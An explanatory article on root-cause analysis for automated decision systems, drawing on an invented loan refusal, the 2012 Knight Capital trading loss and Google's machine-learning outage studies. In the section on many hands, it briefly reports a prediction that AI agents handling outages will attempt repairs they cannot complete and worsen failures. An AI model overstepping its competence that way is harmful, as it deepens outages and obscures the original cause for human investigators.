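# Root-cause analysis of failures in automated decision systems with many components

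## What it means to find the cause of a bad automated decision

Root-cause analysis means working backwards from a failure to the conditions that produced it, so that someone can change them and prevent the failure from happening again. Factories, hospitals and nuclear power stations have used it for decades. Engineers and regulators now also use it on automated decision systems, software that makes or triggers decisions about people, money or other systems without a human deciding each one. Most of these systems have many parts run by different teams or companies, which makes the analysis harder.

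### One loan refusal

Take an invented case. A nurse who earns €3,400 a month before tax applies online for a loan, and her bank refuses her within seconds. Five components (parts of the system with their own inputs and outputs) lie behind that refusal, and they have four owners:

- A credit bureau sends a feed of her borrowing history.
- A data company estimates her monthly income from her bank transactions.
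- The bank runs a risk model, which turns history and income into an estimated chance of default, and a policy rule, which refuses anyone whose chance is above 8%.
- A software supplier runs a notice generator, which picks a reason for the refusal from a list and emails it to her.

These components form a pipeline, the chain that data passes through on the way to a decision. An interface is a point in the pipeline where one component, team or company hands data or work to another.

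Two days earlier, the data company had switched its estimate from income before tax to income after tax because several other clients wanted after-tax figures. The bank had built its risk model on income before tax. The model therefore treated her €2,500 as gross pay and put her chance of default at 9%, when her actual gross pay would have given 6%. The rule refused her. The notice generator then matched the bank's internal reason code to a stock sentence about credit history, so she spent two weeks disputing a bureau file that had no errors.

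The data company's update was the trigger, the last event that set the failure off. Contributing causes are conditions without which the failure would not have happened, or would have been smaller. This failure had several. The bank never recorded that its model depended on gross income (a small case of technical debt, the later problems caused by design shortcuts). Its contract did not require the data company to announce changes. No check compared each week's incomes with the previous week's. The misleading notice also contributed, because it hid the failure for two weeks.

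A root cause is the contributing cause at which an investigation stops, because the investigators expect correcting it to prevent a recurrence. The bank's engineers might stop at the missing announcement, and the data company's engineers at the missing check. Either repair would probably have saved the loan, so the choice between them is partly a matter of judgement.

### The "but for" test

Investigators usually identify a contributing cause with the counterfactual test, which lawyers call the "but for" test. They change one thing, rerun the system or reason through the rerun, and see whether the failure disappears. If restoring €3,400 to the income field, with everything else unchanged, gets the nurse her loan, then the income figure was a cause of the refusal. The notice generator was not a cause, because the bank would still refuse her if it were replaced.

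This works less well when two faults are each sufficient alone. Suppose that the bureau had also attached a stranger's unpaid debt to her file:

| What is wrong in the run | Estimated chance of default | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6% | Loan |
| Income figure only | 9% | Refusal |
| Bureau file only | 11% | Refusal |
| Income figure and bureau file | 14% | Refusal |

The investigator starts from the bottom row. Correcting only the income still leaves a refusal, at 11%, and correcting only the file still leaves one, at 9%. Neither fault passes the test alone, so a careless investigator would conclude that neither mattered. The failure disappears only when both are corrected in the same run. Testing combinations takes more runs. Two suspects have four combinations, and one suspect in each of five components makes 2⁵ = 32. The investigator also needs to know the right value of both inputs,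 but the bank's logs hold only the values that it received.

Faults that are harmful only together cause a different problem. The nurse was originally refused a loan because a model built on before-tax income received an after-tax figure. Changing either the model or the figure to match the other would get the loan approved, so both count as causes, and the test doesn't show which one to repair. Each company can also check its own component against its own specification and find nothing wrong. The physician Richard Cook (1998) argued in *How Complex Systems Fail* that serious accidents normally happen this way, through a combination of small failures that are each necessary but could not cause the accident alone. Both problems also affect failure attribution, the attempt to name the component, agent or step responsible for a failed run.

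### Methods of investigation

The counterfactual test can only check suspected causes that somebody has already thought of. Investigators have several methods for finding possible causes, and each directs their attention to something different.

The five whys is the simplest method. Atlassian's *In defense of 5 whys* traces it to Sakichi Toyoda, the founder of Toyota, in the 1930s. The investigator asks why the problem happened, then why that happened, and so on until they reach a cause worth fixing, usually by about the fifth question. *Applying the Toyota production system*, which describes the method's use in a hospital, adds a useful check. The investigator starts from the supposed root cause and follows the steps forwards to confirm that they lead to the problem.

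In the loan example, the chain of questions might run as follows. Why did the bank refuse her? The estimated risk was 9%. Why 9%? The model received an income of €2,500. Why €2,500? The data company had switched to after-tax income. Why did the bank not know? Nobody told it. Why not? The contract did not require it. This chain is reasonable and passes the forward check. But after the second answer, an investigator could just as well have asked why the model accepted an income 26% lower than the previous month's without flagging it, and would then have found a cause inside the bank.

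In *The Infinite Hows (or, the Dangers Of The Five Whys)* (Kitchen Soap, 2014), the web engineer John Allspaw objects to explaining a failure through a single chain of causes. He takes a textbook example in which a server fails because an engineer misused an obscure subsystem. The engineer misused it for lack of training, which was due to a manager's attitude to training. This chain ends in the personal shortcomings of two people and leaves out which tests gave the engineer confidence in the code, what time pressure there was, and whether the same use had worked before.

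The psychologist James Reason's 1990 model of layered defences directs attention away from the person nearest the accident. Reason pictured an organisation's safeguards as slices of Swiss cheese, as Wong and Pawlicki explain in *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* (2025). Some holes are active failures, such as an unsafe act by front-line staff. Others are latent conditions deeper in the organisation, such as poor training, a design flaw or too few people. The holes open, close and move, and an accident happens when they line up. Latent conditions are the better target for repair because one can cause many different errors. In the pipeline, nobody has a duty to announce changes, and this latent condition spoiled an income figure this month and could spoil a date format next month.

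The Swiss cheese model also tempts people to add more checks. Wong and Pawlicki warn that when a backup check catches an error, hardly anyone notices that the main check missed it, so the main check can deteriorate for years. Checks can also share a weakness. In their example, a second physicist rechecks a radiotherapy plan in the same overworked clinic and misses the same item. Similarly, a bank that added a second risk model using the same income estimate would gain very little protection.

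Both methods have trouble when nothing has broken. Software does not wear out. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, argues in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026) that it mostly causes losses by doing exactly what its developers intended in a setting where that is unsafe. She developed STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which treats accidents as failures of control. A controller, which may be a person, a program or a board of managers, acts on a model of the process it controls, and feedback keeps that model up to date. Accidents can happen when the model no longer matches the process, often because feedback was wrong, late or missing.

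Leveson's worked example is the 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant at Moerdijk, in the Netherlands, where every safety device worked as designed until the vessels burst. Operators were restarting a reactor after a catalyst change and warming it with ethylbenzene. Everyone believed that ethylbenzene could not react with the catalyst. Earlier tests had shown this, but the catalyst's composition had since changed and nobody had repeated them. Gas formed and pressure rose. An automatic protection system shut a line to keep liquid out of the flare. This also trapped the gas. The operators thought the start-up was going too slowly and added heat, with no display of how fast the temperature was rising.

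CAST (Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory) is the investigation technique built on STAMP. Its user draws the whole control structure, from the valves up to management and the regulator, and asks why each controller's actions looked reasonable given the information it had. The nurse's case follows the same pattern as Moerdijk. The bank built on an assumption that was true at the time, but conditions changed and no feedback reached the people who relied on it. CAST requires a lot of evidence. Leveson worked from the official accident report and could only guess at some of the reasons behind management's decisions, because the original investigation had not asked about them. Wong and Pawlicki recommend extending the analysis from the front line to the organisation and society "where resources allow".

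A post-mortem is a written account of an incident's timeline, causes and corrective actions. In a blameless post-mortem, the organisation promises not to punish people for what they report, because people who fear punishment leave things out. Investigators look for why each action made sense at the time. In the procedure Allspaw describes on Kitchen Soap, they let people tell their story before showing them the logs, repeat it back to them, pick out the critical moments, and then reconstruct what each person could see and expected at each one. This partly guards against hindsight, which Cook calls the main obstacle to accident investigation. Once people know the outcome, the warning signs look far more obvious than they were. The data company's engineer, if asked, might explain that three clients had requested after-tax income, all the tests passed, and no list existed of who used the old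 field. An investigator who asked only why she had broken the bank's model would not hear any of this. However, the bank's promise not to punish people does not bind her employer.

### Whether complex systems have root causes

Some of the best-known writers on these methods reject the term "root cause". Cook calls naming one after an accident "fundamentally wrong", because there are always several contributors and none is enough by itself. He attributes the habit to a social need to blame something specific. The safety researcher Sidney Dekker, whom Allspaw quotes, wrote that "cause is something we construct, not find". In Kitchen Soap's *Each necessary, but only jointly sufficient* (2012), Allspaw compares searching for the root cause of a failure to searching for the root cause of a success.

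A passage by Leveson that Allspaw also quotes helps clarify what Dekker means by "constructing". It says investigators stop when they reach a familiar kind of event, find something they can fix, run out of information, or arrive at a politically acceptable answer. None of these reasons is a fact about the accident. In the loan case, the investigation would quite likely stop at the data company, and the bank would then report "a supplier error" as the root cause.

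The practical reply to critics is that someone still has to decide what to repair. People who use root-cause analysis often accept the critics' premise that a failure can have several causes. *Improving Fidelity of Translation of the Stepping On Falls Prevention Program*, a study of a health programme, allows for "one or more" root causes and defines them as causes whose correction should keep the problem from returning. *Root causes and fields of action to address unplanned hospitalisation* assumes that several causes add up, then works through four steps (collect data, chart the causal factors, identify root causes, recommend). In a comment on Allspaw's 2012 post, Bill Wilson recalled that his nuclear industry training around 1994 already treated two or three root causes as normal. In his first big investigation he nevertheless found just one, which was useful to know whether or not one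 calls it a root cause. A software vendor had concentrated so hard on preventing unintended changes that it barely tested whether the intended changes worked, and the same gap had caused trouble several times in the previous two years.

Another reader settled much of the disagreement by distinguishing a single action that would have prevented a disaster from a single cause of it. Cook's argument about joint sufficiency does not apply if "root cause" means the place where a repair will do the most good. Allspaw concedes that the five whys can start people thinking.

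The critics have stronger evidence about how organisations use the method. *The process and perspective of serious incident investigations*, a review of work on community mental health services, reports that root-cause analysis dominates in more than 80% of the literature, yet investigators there rarely find root causes. *Rebuilding trust in just culture* cites Kellogg and colleagues, who found that hospital analyses most often led to more training and a reminder of the policy, and seldom to a redesigned process. Reason (1997) explained such remedies as a way to relieve anxiety, because the organisation can be seen to do something. However, the just culture article notes that nobody has rigorously studied whether root-cause analysis is effective, so these findings are better evidence that the remedies are weak than that the method cannot work.

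Cook also objects that an identical accident is very unlikely to recur, because the mixture of hidden flaws keeps changing, and that remedies aimed at the last accident mostly add complexity. This objection fits automated decisions less well than hospitals, because software repeats its errors. A bank that decides two thousand applications a day would have gone on misreading incomes until someone changed the field, so the narrow repair is worth making at once. Cook's warning still applies to the other unrecorded assumptions in the pipeline, which that repair would not fix.

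### Many hands

To choose a repair, somebody must be able to see the candidates and have the power to change them. In *Accountability in a computerized society*, Helen Nissenbaum (1996) listed four barriers to holding anyone answerable for harm done through computers: many hands, the acceptance of bugs as inevitable, the use of the computer as a scapegoat, and software companies' habit of claiming ownership without liability. The problem of many hands is that when many people contribute to an outcome, it may be impossible to hold any one of them responsible. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), a restatement that Nissenbaum co-wrote, describes this problem at several levels: no single person in a company makes all the development decisions, separate groups write separate modules, programs depend on other programs, and hardware may be at fault as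 well as code. Machine learning involves still more people, since one group may choose the data, another train the model, often starting from one that another company trained, and a third monitor it.

In *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023) describe systems in which data flows link separate organisations and each controls its own part. Typically no one controls the whole. A biased service passes its bias to every application that relies on it, and the customer may notice only when something behaves oddly, without being able to tell where in the chain the problem began. They call the limit of what a participant can see the accountability horizon. A company generally knows the firms it deals with directly, perhaps knows the firms one step beyond, and may know nothing about those further out. The chain can also differ from one run to the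 next, depending on the data, so it may not be clear until after the outcome which organisations were involved.

The evidence an investigator needs is divided among the companies in the same way as the responsibility. The bureau has the nurse's raw file. The data company has the log of its update. The bank has the model, the rule and the number €2,500, which is not marked as after-tax. The notice supplier has the table that turned a reason code into a sentence about credit history. The nurse, who has the strongest reason to ask, has only the email. Cobbe and colleagues add that companies do not know which records to keep if they do not know whom they may have to answer to.

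Cooper and colleagues regard tracing harm through borrowed models as a technical challenge that can be addressed, whereas Cobbe and colleagues think the accountability horizon is not easily overcome. These views are more compatible than they seem, because an engineer with access to all five components could find the nurse's problem in an afternoon, but getting that access depends on contracts, trade secrets and law. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) notes that suppliers keep knowledge of risks to themselves, most likely for commercial reasons, and that some risks arise only from the interaction of their products, so no supplier knows of them. It proposes dividing responsibility according to each party's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm. Applying that rule requires knowing who depends on whom, and *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) finds that researchers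 have so far documented few of these dependencies.

The evidence also changes over time. After the refusal, the nurse applies to four other lenders. Each application adds an enquiry to her bureau file and raises her estimated risk. This is a small feedback loop (a path by which a system's outputs change its own later inputs). A rerun next month on fresh data would refuse her for a different reason. In QCon San Francisco's *It's Never the Thing That Broke* (2026), Vanessa Huerta Granda, who manages resilience engineering at the online lender Enova, describes the same difficulty with AI agents, which are models that use tools to pursue a task over many steps. Their prompts, tools and permissions change so often that the system may be different by the time an investigation ends. In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, Hochstein (2026) expects a worse problem once companies let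 agents respond to outages. Hochstein predicts that agents will try to repair a fault they can't fix and make it worse, and that the people who arrive afterwards will have to separate the original failure from the effects of the agents' actions.

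## Knight Capital, 2012: a trading firm misreads its own fault

Human engineers can also make a failure worse while trying to repair it. On 1 August 2012, the order router at Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, ran out of control for about 45 minutes and cost the firm more than $460 million. During that time, staff attempted a repair that spread the fault from one server to all eight. The engineers misread the evidence even though Knight owned every component involved and they didn't need another company's logs or permission to investigate.

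The main public record is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order in which the US markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), settled its case against the firm. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying its findings.

### An old function and a reused flag

Knight handled about 10% of trading in US-listed shares. Its router, SMARS, took "parent" orders from other parts of Knight's system and split them into smaller "child" orders, which it sent to exchanges and other trading venues. A parent order for 1,000 shares might become ten child orders for 100 each. The router had to count the shares as they traded so that it would stop at 1,000.

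Power Peg, an old function of Knight's router, once used a counter to stop when an order was complete. Knight stopped using the function in 2003 but left the code on its live servers, where an order could still call it. In 2005 engineers moved the counter to an earlier point in the router's code because another application needed it. They did not retest Power Peg, which could no longer stop when an order was complete. This did no harm for seven years because nothing called the function.

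In 2012 Knight prepared for the Retail Liquidity Program, a New York Stock Exchange scheme for small investors' orders that was due to start on 1 August. Its engineers wrote new router code to replace Power Peg and reused the yes/no flag that had once switched Power Peg on. Setting the flag to "yes" now turned on the new code on servers that had it, but still turned on Power Peg on servers with the old code. Knight installed the new code in stages from 27 July, but a technician did not copy it to one of the eight servers, and no second technician checked the work.

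When the flagged orders arrived on 1 August, seven servers processed them correctly. The eighth sent child orders continuously, regardless of how many shares had already traded. Another part of Knight's system registered that the parent orders were complete, but that information never reached SMARS. SMARS turned 212 parent orders into about 4 million trades in 154 stocks, roughly 19,000 per order. Knight ended up holding about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and owing about $3.15 billion of shares it had sold but did not own. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight's trades made up more than half of the volume.

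The flagged orders were the trigger. The leftover code, the missing counter, the reused flag and the missed server were contributing causes. Each passes the counterfactual test, because the runaway would not have happened if Knight had deleted Power Peg, left the counter in place, chosen a new flag or copied the new code to all eight servers.

### The morning of 1 August

The first evidence of the fault came at about 8:01 a.m. Eastern time, when SMARS began processing some early orders for the new scheme and an internal system started emailing a group of staff. The emails referred to SMARS and described an error as "Power Peg disabled". The system had sent 97 of them by the time the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

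The SEC rightly calls the emails a potential opportunity to find the fault before the market opened, because they named the right piece of code. But their wording was less helpful than it looks now, since someone who knew that Knight was removing Power Peg might well have taken "disabled" as good news. Knight's staff had not ignored an alarm, because the firm had never connected these emails to its monitoring. The SEC suggested doing so, whereas *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes the emails as 97 untreated alerts and recommends more discipline in handling alerts.

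At 9:30 senior staff saw a large position building up in the "33 Account", where Knight temporarily held trades that its systems could not match to a customer's order. The account mixed positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where these came from. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not linked it to anything that could block orders. Knight built up its final positions at an average of almost $150 million a minute, so the account would have passed the limit in about a second. Knight's main monitoring tool did not display limits or raise alarms, and it lagged when volumes were high, so some of its figures were wrong.

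The technology team then looked for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they uninstalled the new code from the seven servers that had it. This rollback to the previous version meant that flagged orders could again activate Power Peg on all seven.

| Period | Flagged orders | Seven servers | Eighth server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 27 July | None | Old code, harmless | Old code, harmless |
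| 1 August, from the open | Arriving | New code, correct | Old code, runaway |
| 1 August, after the rollback | Arriving | Old code, runaway | Old code, runaway |

The order does not give the time of the rollback or how many of the 212 parent orders the eighth server handled, so readers cannot work out from it how much of the loss the mistaken repair caused. It also does not explain how staff stopped the router at around 10:15.

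### Why the rollback was a reasonable guess

The staff knew that they had just installed new code, that the scheme it served had started that morning, and that the trouble began at the open. The previous version had run for years without this problem. It was natural to suspect the new code, and experience elsewhere supports that inference. *Failures and Fixes* (2020), a study of software incidents, traces seven incidents in its first phase and three in its second to a deployment of code or settings. In one of them, the deployment itself had failed and left the application half-installed, which is closer to what happened at Knight. In *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident* (Kitchen Soap, 2013), John Allspaw asks whether anyone should be surprised that engineers who had a problem after a deployment went back to the last version that worked.

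Faulty new code and new code missing from a server would both cause trouble on launch day. To tell them apart, the team needed to see each server's output separately. Faulty code would have caused errors on the seven servers that had it, while missing code would have caused errors only on the eighth. The order does not indicate that anyone had such a breakdown. Staff could see only a single account with everything mixed together.

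The rollback also failed to return the system to its late-July state. It brought back the old code but left the flag set on incoming orders, and the old code had been safe only because no order carried that flag. Knight would have had to undo both changes. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* includes automated rollback among the controls the case calls for, but automatically rolling back only the code would have done the same damage sooner.

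In effect, the team ran a counterfactual test on a live system. The failure got worse, which was strong evidence that the old code was at fault, but the test also left Knight with more unwanted shares. Disconnecting SMARS from the market would not have required a diagnosis. The SEC found that Knight lacked clear guidance for its technology staff on when to do that.

Allspaw (2019) objects that critics who say Knight should have halted at once are relying on hindsight. When the New York Stock Exchange stopped trading over a technical fault in July 2015, the *New York Times* ran an opinion piece treating the halt as unnecessary. This is a good reason not to blame Knight's staff. It is also a good reason to write the rule for halting beforehand, because engineers who expect criticism whether or not they halt will probably keep diagnosing for too long.

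### Five whys and four repairs

The five whys gives a tidy chain here:

1. Why did Knight lose more than $460 million? It had traded billions of dollars' worth of shares that no customer had ordered.
2. Why? SMARS kept sending child orders for parent orders that were already complete.
3. Why? Flagged orders activated Power Peg on the eighth server, and Power Peg no longer had its counter.
4. Why was Power Peg still on that server? A technician had not copied the new code there.
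5. Why did nobody notice? Knight had no written procedure that required a second technician to check.

Each answer has support in the order, yet the chain depends on which question the investigator asks next. After the second answer one could ask why nothing blocked the surplus orders. After the third, one could ask why nobody retested Power Peg in 2005. These questions lead to different repairs:

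| Stopping point | Repair | Effect on 1 August | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment | A tool that confirms the new code is on all eight servers | No runaway | Faults in correctly installed code |
| Dead code | Delete unused functions and retest any that stay | No runaway | Faults in code that is in use |
| No pre-trade limits | Block orders automatically once positions reach a limit | A runaway that ends early | The original fault |
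| No written procedure | A second check of each deployment, and a rule for when to disconnect | Possibly none, or a shorter one | Staff may skip steps under pressure |

An investigator could also stop at the fourth answer and retrain or dismiss the technician. Moore, Morris and Sim (1998) argue in *Counterfactual Thinking About Accidents and the Human Error Fallacy* that this mistake comes partly from how people mentally "undo" an accident. They imagine a slightly different event that would have averted it, then try to change the employees instead of the technology or the organisation. At Knight, that would have left seven-year-old defective code on a live server, where another missed copy could trigger it again.

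The order also doesn't explain why the technician missed the server. Later writers have supplied details that are not in the SEC's findings. *Software is infrastructure* (2025) mentions a deployment script that failed silently, and *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026) adds that it failed when its connections to the servers dropped. The difference matters because if the technician simply forgot to copy the code, the remedy is to have a second person check the deployment rather than to improve a script.

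*Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) names deployment as the dominant risk and calculates a 98% chance of failure per deployment from a loss of $440 million, an automation level of 0.9 and an assumed maximum exposure of $500 million. But the size of one loss cannot show how often a firm's deployments fail, and with the SEC's loss figure of $460 million, the same formula gives an impossible 102%.

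### Where the SEC stopped

The SEC found failings at all four points in the table, but its case centred on the missing limits. The first charge listed in its press release (SEC, 2013) was that Knight lacked adequate controls immediately before orders went to the market, such as a comparison of the orders leaving the router with those entering it. In its order, the SEC treated Knight's mistakes with code as more consequential because those controls were missing.

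The case was the SEC's first enforcement action under its market access rule, adopted in 2010. The rule, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), applies to brokers with direct access to exchanges. It requires controls "reasonably designed" to limit their financial exposure, including controls that reject orders above preset capital thresholds and orders that look erroneous or duplicated. The SEC's guide for small firms, *Rule 15c3-5*, presents the rule as a response to the risks of fast automated trading. Because the rule does not set standards for good software, leaving a dead function on a server was not in itself a violation, but having no adequate control to contain it was. The SEC therefore treated the missed server and the untested counter as evidence of inadequate procedures, under the rule's general requirement to manage the risks of market access.

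Stopping there also made engineering sense, because a limit on positions works whatever the fault is, even one nobody has imagined. Knight had recently shown the weakness of narrower repairs. In October 2011 one of its trading desks kept using test data after a weekend exercise, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight restricted that system to market hours, made it stop quoting prices after a trade, and added a line to a checklist. None of these changes applied to SMARS. When Knight assessed its compliance with the new rule, staff mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, without considering what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. In March 2012 the chief executive and eight senior employees signed off on the controls, and the SEC accepts that all of them believed the firm complied.

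Allspaw argues on Kitchen Soap that engineers should not treat the SEC's order as a post-mortem. The SEC's task was to compare Knight's conduct with a rule, and words such as "adequate" and "reasonably designed" are easy to apply after a large loss. A reader replied that the SEC had demanded controls at the market gateway well before the accident, so hindsight played little part in its judgment. Allspaw answered that the rule leaves each firm to decide which thresholds are "appropriate". The reader has the better case on thresholds, since Knight had no automatic firm-wide threshold at any level. Allspaw's objection is stronger against the findings about the emails and the second technician, where the SEC reasoned backwards from a known fault.

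Allspaw is also right that the order contains no account from the technician of why he thought the job was complete, and none from the team of what led it to the rollback. He notes that electronic trading had no equivalent of the independent board that investigates US aviation accidents separately from the regulator. Any fuller explanation would have had to come from Knight.

The remedy was broader than the legal argument. Knight paid a $12 million penalty and had to hire an independent consultant to review its software development, deployments, order routers, capital thresholds and incident response, and to carry out the consultant's recommendations. According to ACA Global's *FINRA Releases 2026 Oversight Report Highlighting AI, Cybersecurity, and Compliance Risks*, FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulator, still expects firms to have pre-trade financial controls and to document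 any changes to those controls during the day.

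## Google's machine learning pipelines: technical debt and a decade of outages

Knight's failure involved a function its engineers had stopped using and a counter they had moved seven years earlier. Both are examples of technical debt, a metaphor that Ward Cunningham introduced in 1992. Engineers at Google argued in *Machine Learning: The High Interest Credit Card of Technical Debt* (2014) that machine learning adds kinds of debt that ordinary software doesn't have. Sculley, Holt and colleagues developed the argument in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015). A compiler can list which parts of an ordinary program depend on each other. But a machine learning model gets much of its behaviour from data, and few tools at the time recorded which data a model depended on or who depended on the model.

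### How each kind of debt hides a cause

The 2015 paper treats these debts mainly as obstacles to maintenance, but they also make failures harder to diagnose. The invented bank that refused the nurse can illustrate most of them. It still refuses anyone whose estimated chance of default is above 8%.

Entanglement means that when one of a model's inputs changes, training may give all the others different weights. Sculley and colleagues call this the CACE principle, "Changing Anything Changes Everything". Suppose a fault sets every applicant's years in their current job to zero. At the next monthly retraining, the bank's model stops using that field and relies more on rent. A tenant whose estimated risk was 7% now gets 9%, and the bank refuses him. The investigator finds the broken field, enters the right value, reruns the application and still gets 9%, because the new model ignores the field.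 This counterfactual test appears to rule out the real cause. A proper test would require repairing the training data and retraining the model, which takes far more work than one rerun.

A correction cascade is a chain of models in which each adjusts the output of the one before. Suppose the bank's main model overestimates the risk of self-employed applicants by three points. Another team doesn't retrain it, but adds a small model that subtracts three points. Later, the main model's owners fix the original error. For a self-employed applicant whose actual risk is 10%, the scores change as follows:

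| | Main model | Correction | Final score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fix | 13% | −3 points | 10% | Refusal |
| After the fix | 10% | −3 points | 7% | Loan |

The bank now approves loans it should refuse. An investigator looking for a component that got worse will not find one, because the main model improved and the correction did not change. Sculley and colleagues call this an improvement deadlock, since improving any one model makes the whole system worse.

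Undeclared consumers are systems that use a model's output without the model owner's knowledge. Suppose the bank's credit card team copies risk scores from a log file to set spending limits. When the loan team recalibrates its scores, thousands of limits drop overnight. The card team finds no changes in its own code, and the loan team does not connect the complaints with its update because it has no record that anyone else uses the scores. Access restrictions help because other teams must then declare themselves before they can read the scores.

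The nurse's refusal came from an unstable data dependency, an input that changes over time, often because another team controls it. Even correcting an input can make a model's estimates worse. If the data company had always reported incomes 10% too low, the bank's model would have adapted to the low figures, and accurate ones would distort its estimates. An investigator who checked the data would find that it had become more accurate. The bank could keep using a frozen copy of the input until it had tested the new version, but the copy would go out of date.

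Underused data dependencies are inputs that add little to a model's accuracy. In the paper's example, a company changes its product numbering and leaves both the old and new numbers in its model to ease the switch. A year later, someone deletes the code that fills in the old numbers, which the model still uses for some products. The deletion looks harmless, but it is dangerous because of the earlier decision to keep the old numbers in the model. Engineers can look for such inputs by removing one at a time and measuring the effect on accuracy. This method has the same weakness as the counterfactual test when two faults are each sufficient to cause a failure. If two inputs carry the same information, removing either one alone doesn't affect accuracy, even though removing both would.

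Configuration debt builds up in the settings that control which inputs, dates and substitutes a system uses. Sculley and colleagues list typical complications: one input was logged wrongly from 14 to 17 September, another does not exist before 7 October, and a third is unavailable in the live system, which uses two substitutes instead. An investigator who reruns an old decision must reproduce every exception that applied that day. If she uses the training settings by mistake, the rerun may approve a loan that the live system refused, for reasons unrelated to the fault.

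The paper also covers hidden feedback loops, which are discussed in the next section. It gives examples but no figures for how often any of these debts caused a failure. The Knight example does not quite fit, because the paper attributes the loss to "obsolete experimental codepaths", but Power Peg was a working function that Knight had retired.

### Ninety-six outages

Five years later, in *How ML Breaks*, Google engineers Papasian and Underwood (2020) reviewed the outages of one of the company's largest and oldest continuous pipelines, drawing on almost 15 years of experience. They sorted the outages by whether they were specific to machine learning and by whether they happened because the system is distributed, meaning that it runs on many machines that have to coordinate. Most were not specific to machine learning.

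Their summary of the talk gives no counts, but two other accounts do. The Stanford course notes *Data distribution shifts and monitoring* (2022) report that 60 of 96 failures had causes not directly related to machine learning, which leaves 36, or 37.5%. Their colleague McGlohon's slides about the same study, *Demystifying ML in Production* (2021), describe 30% as "inherent to ML" and 40% as "inherent to distributed systems". Thirty per cent of 96 is about 29, so perhaps seven outages were borderline. Typical causes were scheduler errors, incorrectly joined data, poorly validated releases and overloaded servers.

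This is fairly consistent with the technical debt argument, since Sculley and colleagues also expected most of the trouble to lie outside the learning algorithm. They estimated that a mature system might be at most 5% machine learning code, with the rest moving data in and out. They also described "pipeline jungles", tangles of data preparation steps that grew without a plan. These typically produce badly joined data, which the Google study counted as an ordinary software problem. If so little of the code is machine learning, 30% of outages is a large share.

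The counts can help an investigator decide where to look first, as can Google's *Results of Postmortem Analysis*, a tally from thousands of the company's post-mortems between 2010 and 2017. New software triggered 37% of those outages and new configuration 31%, so more than two-thirds started with a change that engineers had just made. A trigger is different from a root cause, though, and Google's post-mortem template includes both.

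An outage log records only the failures a company noticed and thought serious enough to write up, so it can't show what share of all failures each kind made up. If Google's pipeline had also produced 100 batches of poor predictions that nobody noticed, all for reasons specific to machine learning, the machine learning share would rise from 36 of 96 (38%) to 136 of 196 (69%), reversing the main finding. Underwood (2021) warns in *ML Outage Fable* that model quality is hard to monitor, so the public is often first to detect an incident. The log also comes from one pipeline at a company with unusually strong engineering, and counting outages gives a ten-minute stall the same weight as a week of bad predictions.

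### Errors without an alarm

A model that receives bad data usually still returns a number. In the Stanford notes' example of a translation service, users notice immediately if no translation appears, but a user who doesn't know the language may rely on a wrong one.

Engineers could catch wrong predictions by comparing them with labels, the true outcomes, but Shankar and Parameswaran (2021), in *Towards Observability for Production Machine Learning Pipelines*, explain that labels often arrive late or for only a few predictions. A map service learns how long a journey took as soon as it ends. Cardholders typically have one to three months to dispute a payment, so a faulty fraud detector can let fraud through for that long before engineers see it in their accuracy figures. A lender may wait years for a default, and it never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid, so the nurse's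 refusal will not count as an error in any accuracy figure the bank can calculate.

Without labels, engineers often monitor a model's inputs for changes, but this produces many false alarms. Shankar and Parameswaran trained a model on New York taxi rides from January 2020 to predict whether a passenger would tip more than 20% of the fare. They compared later weeks with the training data using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures how far apart two distributions are. The test found statistically significant differences from February onwards, but the model's accuracy began to fall only in late March. With enough data, even trivial differences become statistically significant, and a model with thousands of inputs can set off thousands of such alarms.

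They suggest estimating accuracy from groups instead. Suppose the model was right for 80% of training rides from the Financial District and 50% from Midtown. If live traffic has 100 rides from the Financial District and 500 from Midtown, the estimate is:

(0.8 × 100 + 0.5 × 500) ÷ 600 = 55%

This shows the effect of a change in the mix of rides, but assumes that accuracy within each neighbourhood has stayed the same. It would therefore miss a fault like the one in another of their examples, where engineers switch to a map service that returns kilometres instead of miles.

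Their case study, with some details altered for confidentiality, describes two failures at a company whose app runs about 20 prediction tasks, each with roughly 10,000 inputs. In one, the job that refreshed data about users had not run successfully for weeks, so the models kept reading old values and did badly for new users. In the other, a new release of the app had no sound, so people engaged less with the recommended content and the models' accuracy fell. The data broke none of the company's hard rules, and most of the tools for detecting shifts in the data flagged every input. A diagnostic tool ranked the inputs by how unusual their recent behaviour was, and those related to sound came top. An engineer guessed that the audio was broken and found the faulty change.

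The silent app would probably count as an ordinary software bug in an outage log, although its symptom was a worse model. The company discovered both failures through a drop in accuracy, which it could measure because late labels were not its main problem. The case study therefore supports using the tool for diagnosis but provides little evidence about detecting errors when labels don't arrive.

### Who does the diagnosing

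*Operationalizing Machine Learning*, a 2022 interview study led by Shreya Shankar, found that much of this work depends on people's memory. It reports that engineers take turns on call, roll models back, and write elaborate rules to block incorrect outputs. Much of what they know about their pipelines is undocumented "tribal knowledge". An engineer rushing to fix a fault has little time to record each change, so the next investigator lacks that record.

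The researchers had expected maintaining a model to take fewer people than building one. *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (2024), a later paper from the same research, reports instead that keeping models running takes a great deal of manual, repetitive teamwork. Underwood (2021), in *SRE for ML*, calls the question of which team should do this work "unsolved". The people who built a model understand what it is meant to do, but he notes that once a model is stable, its quality problems often come from stalled pipelines or wrong settings, which reliability engineers know better.

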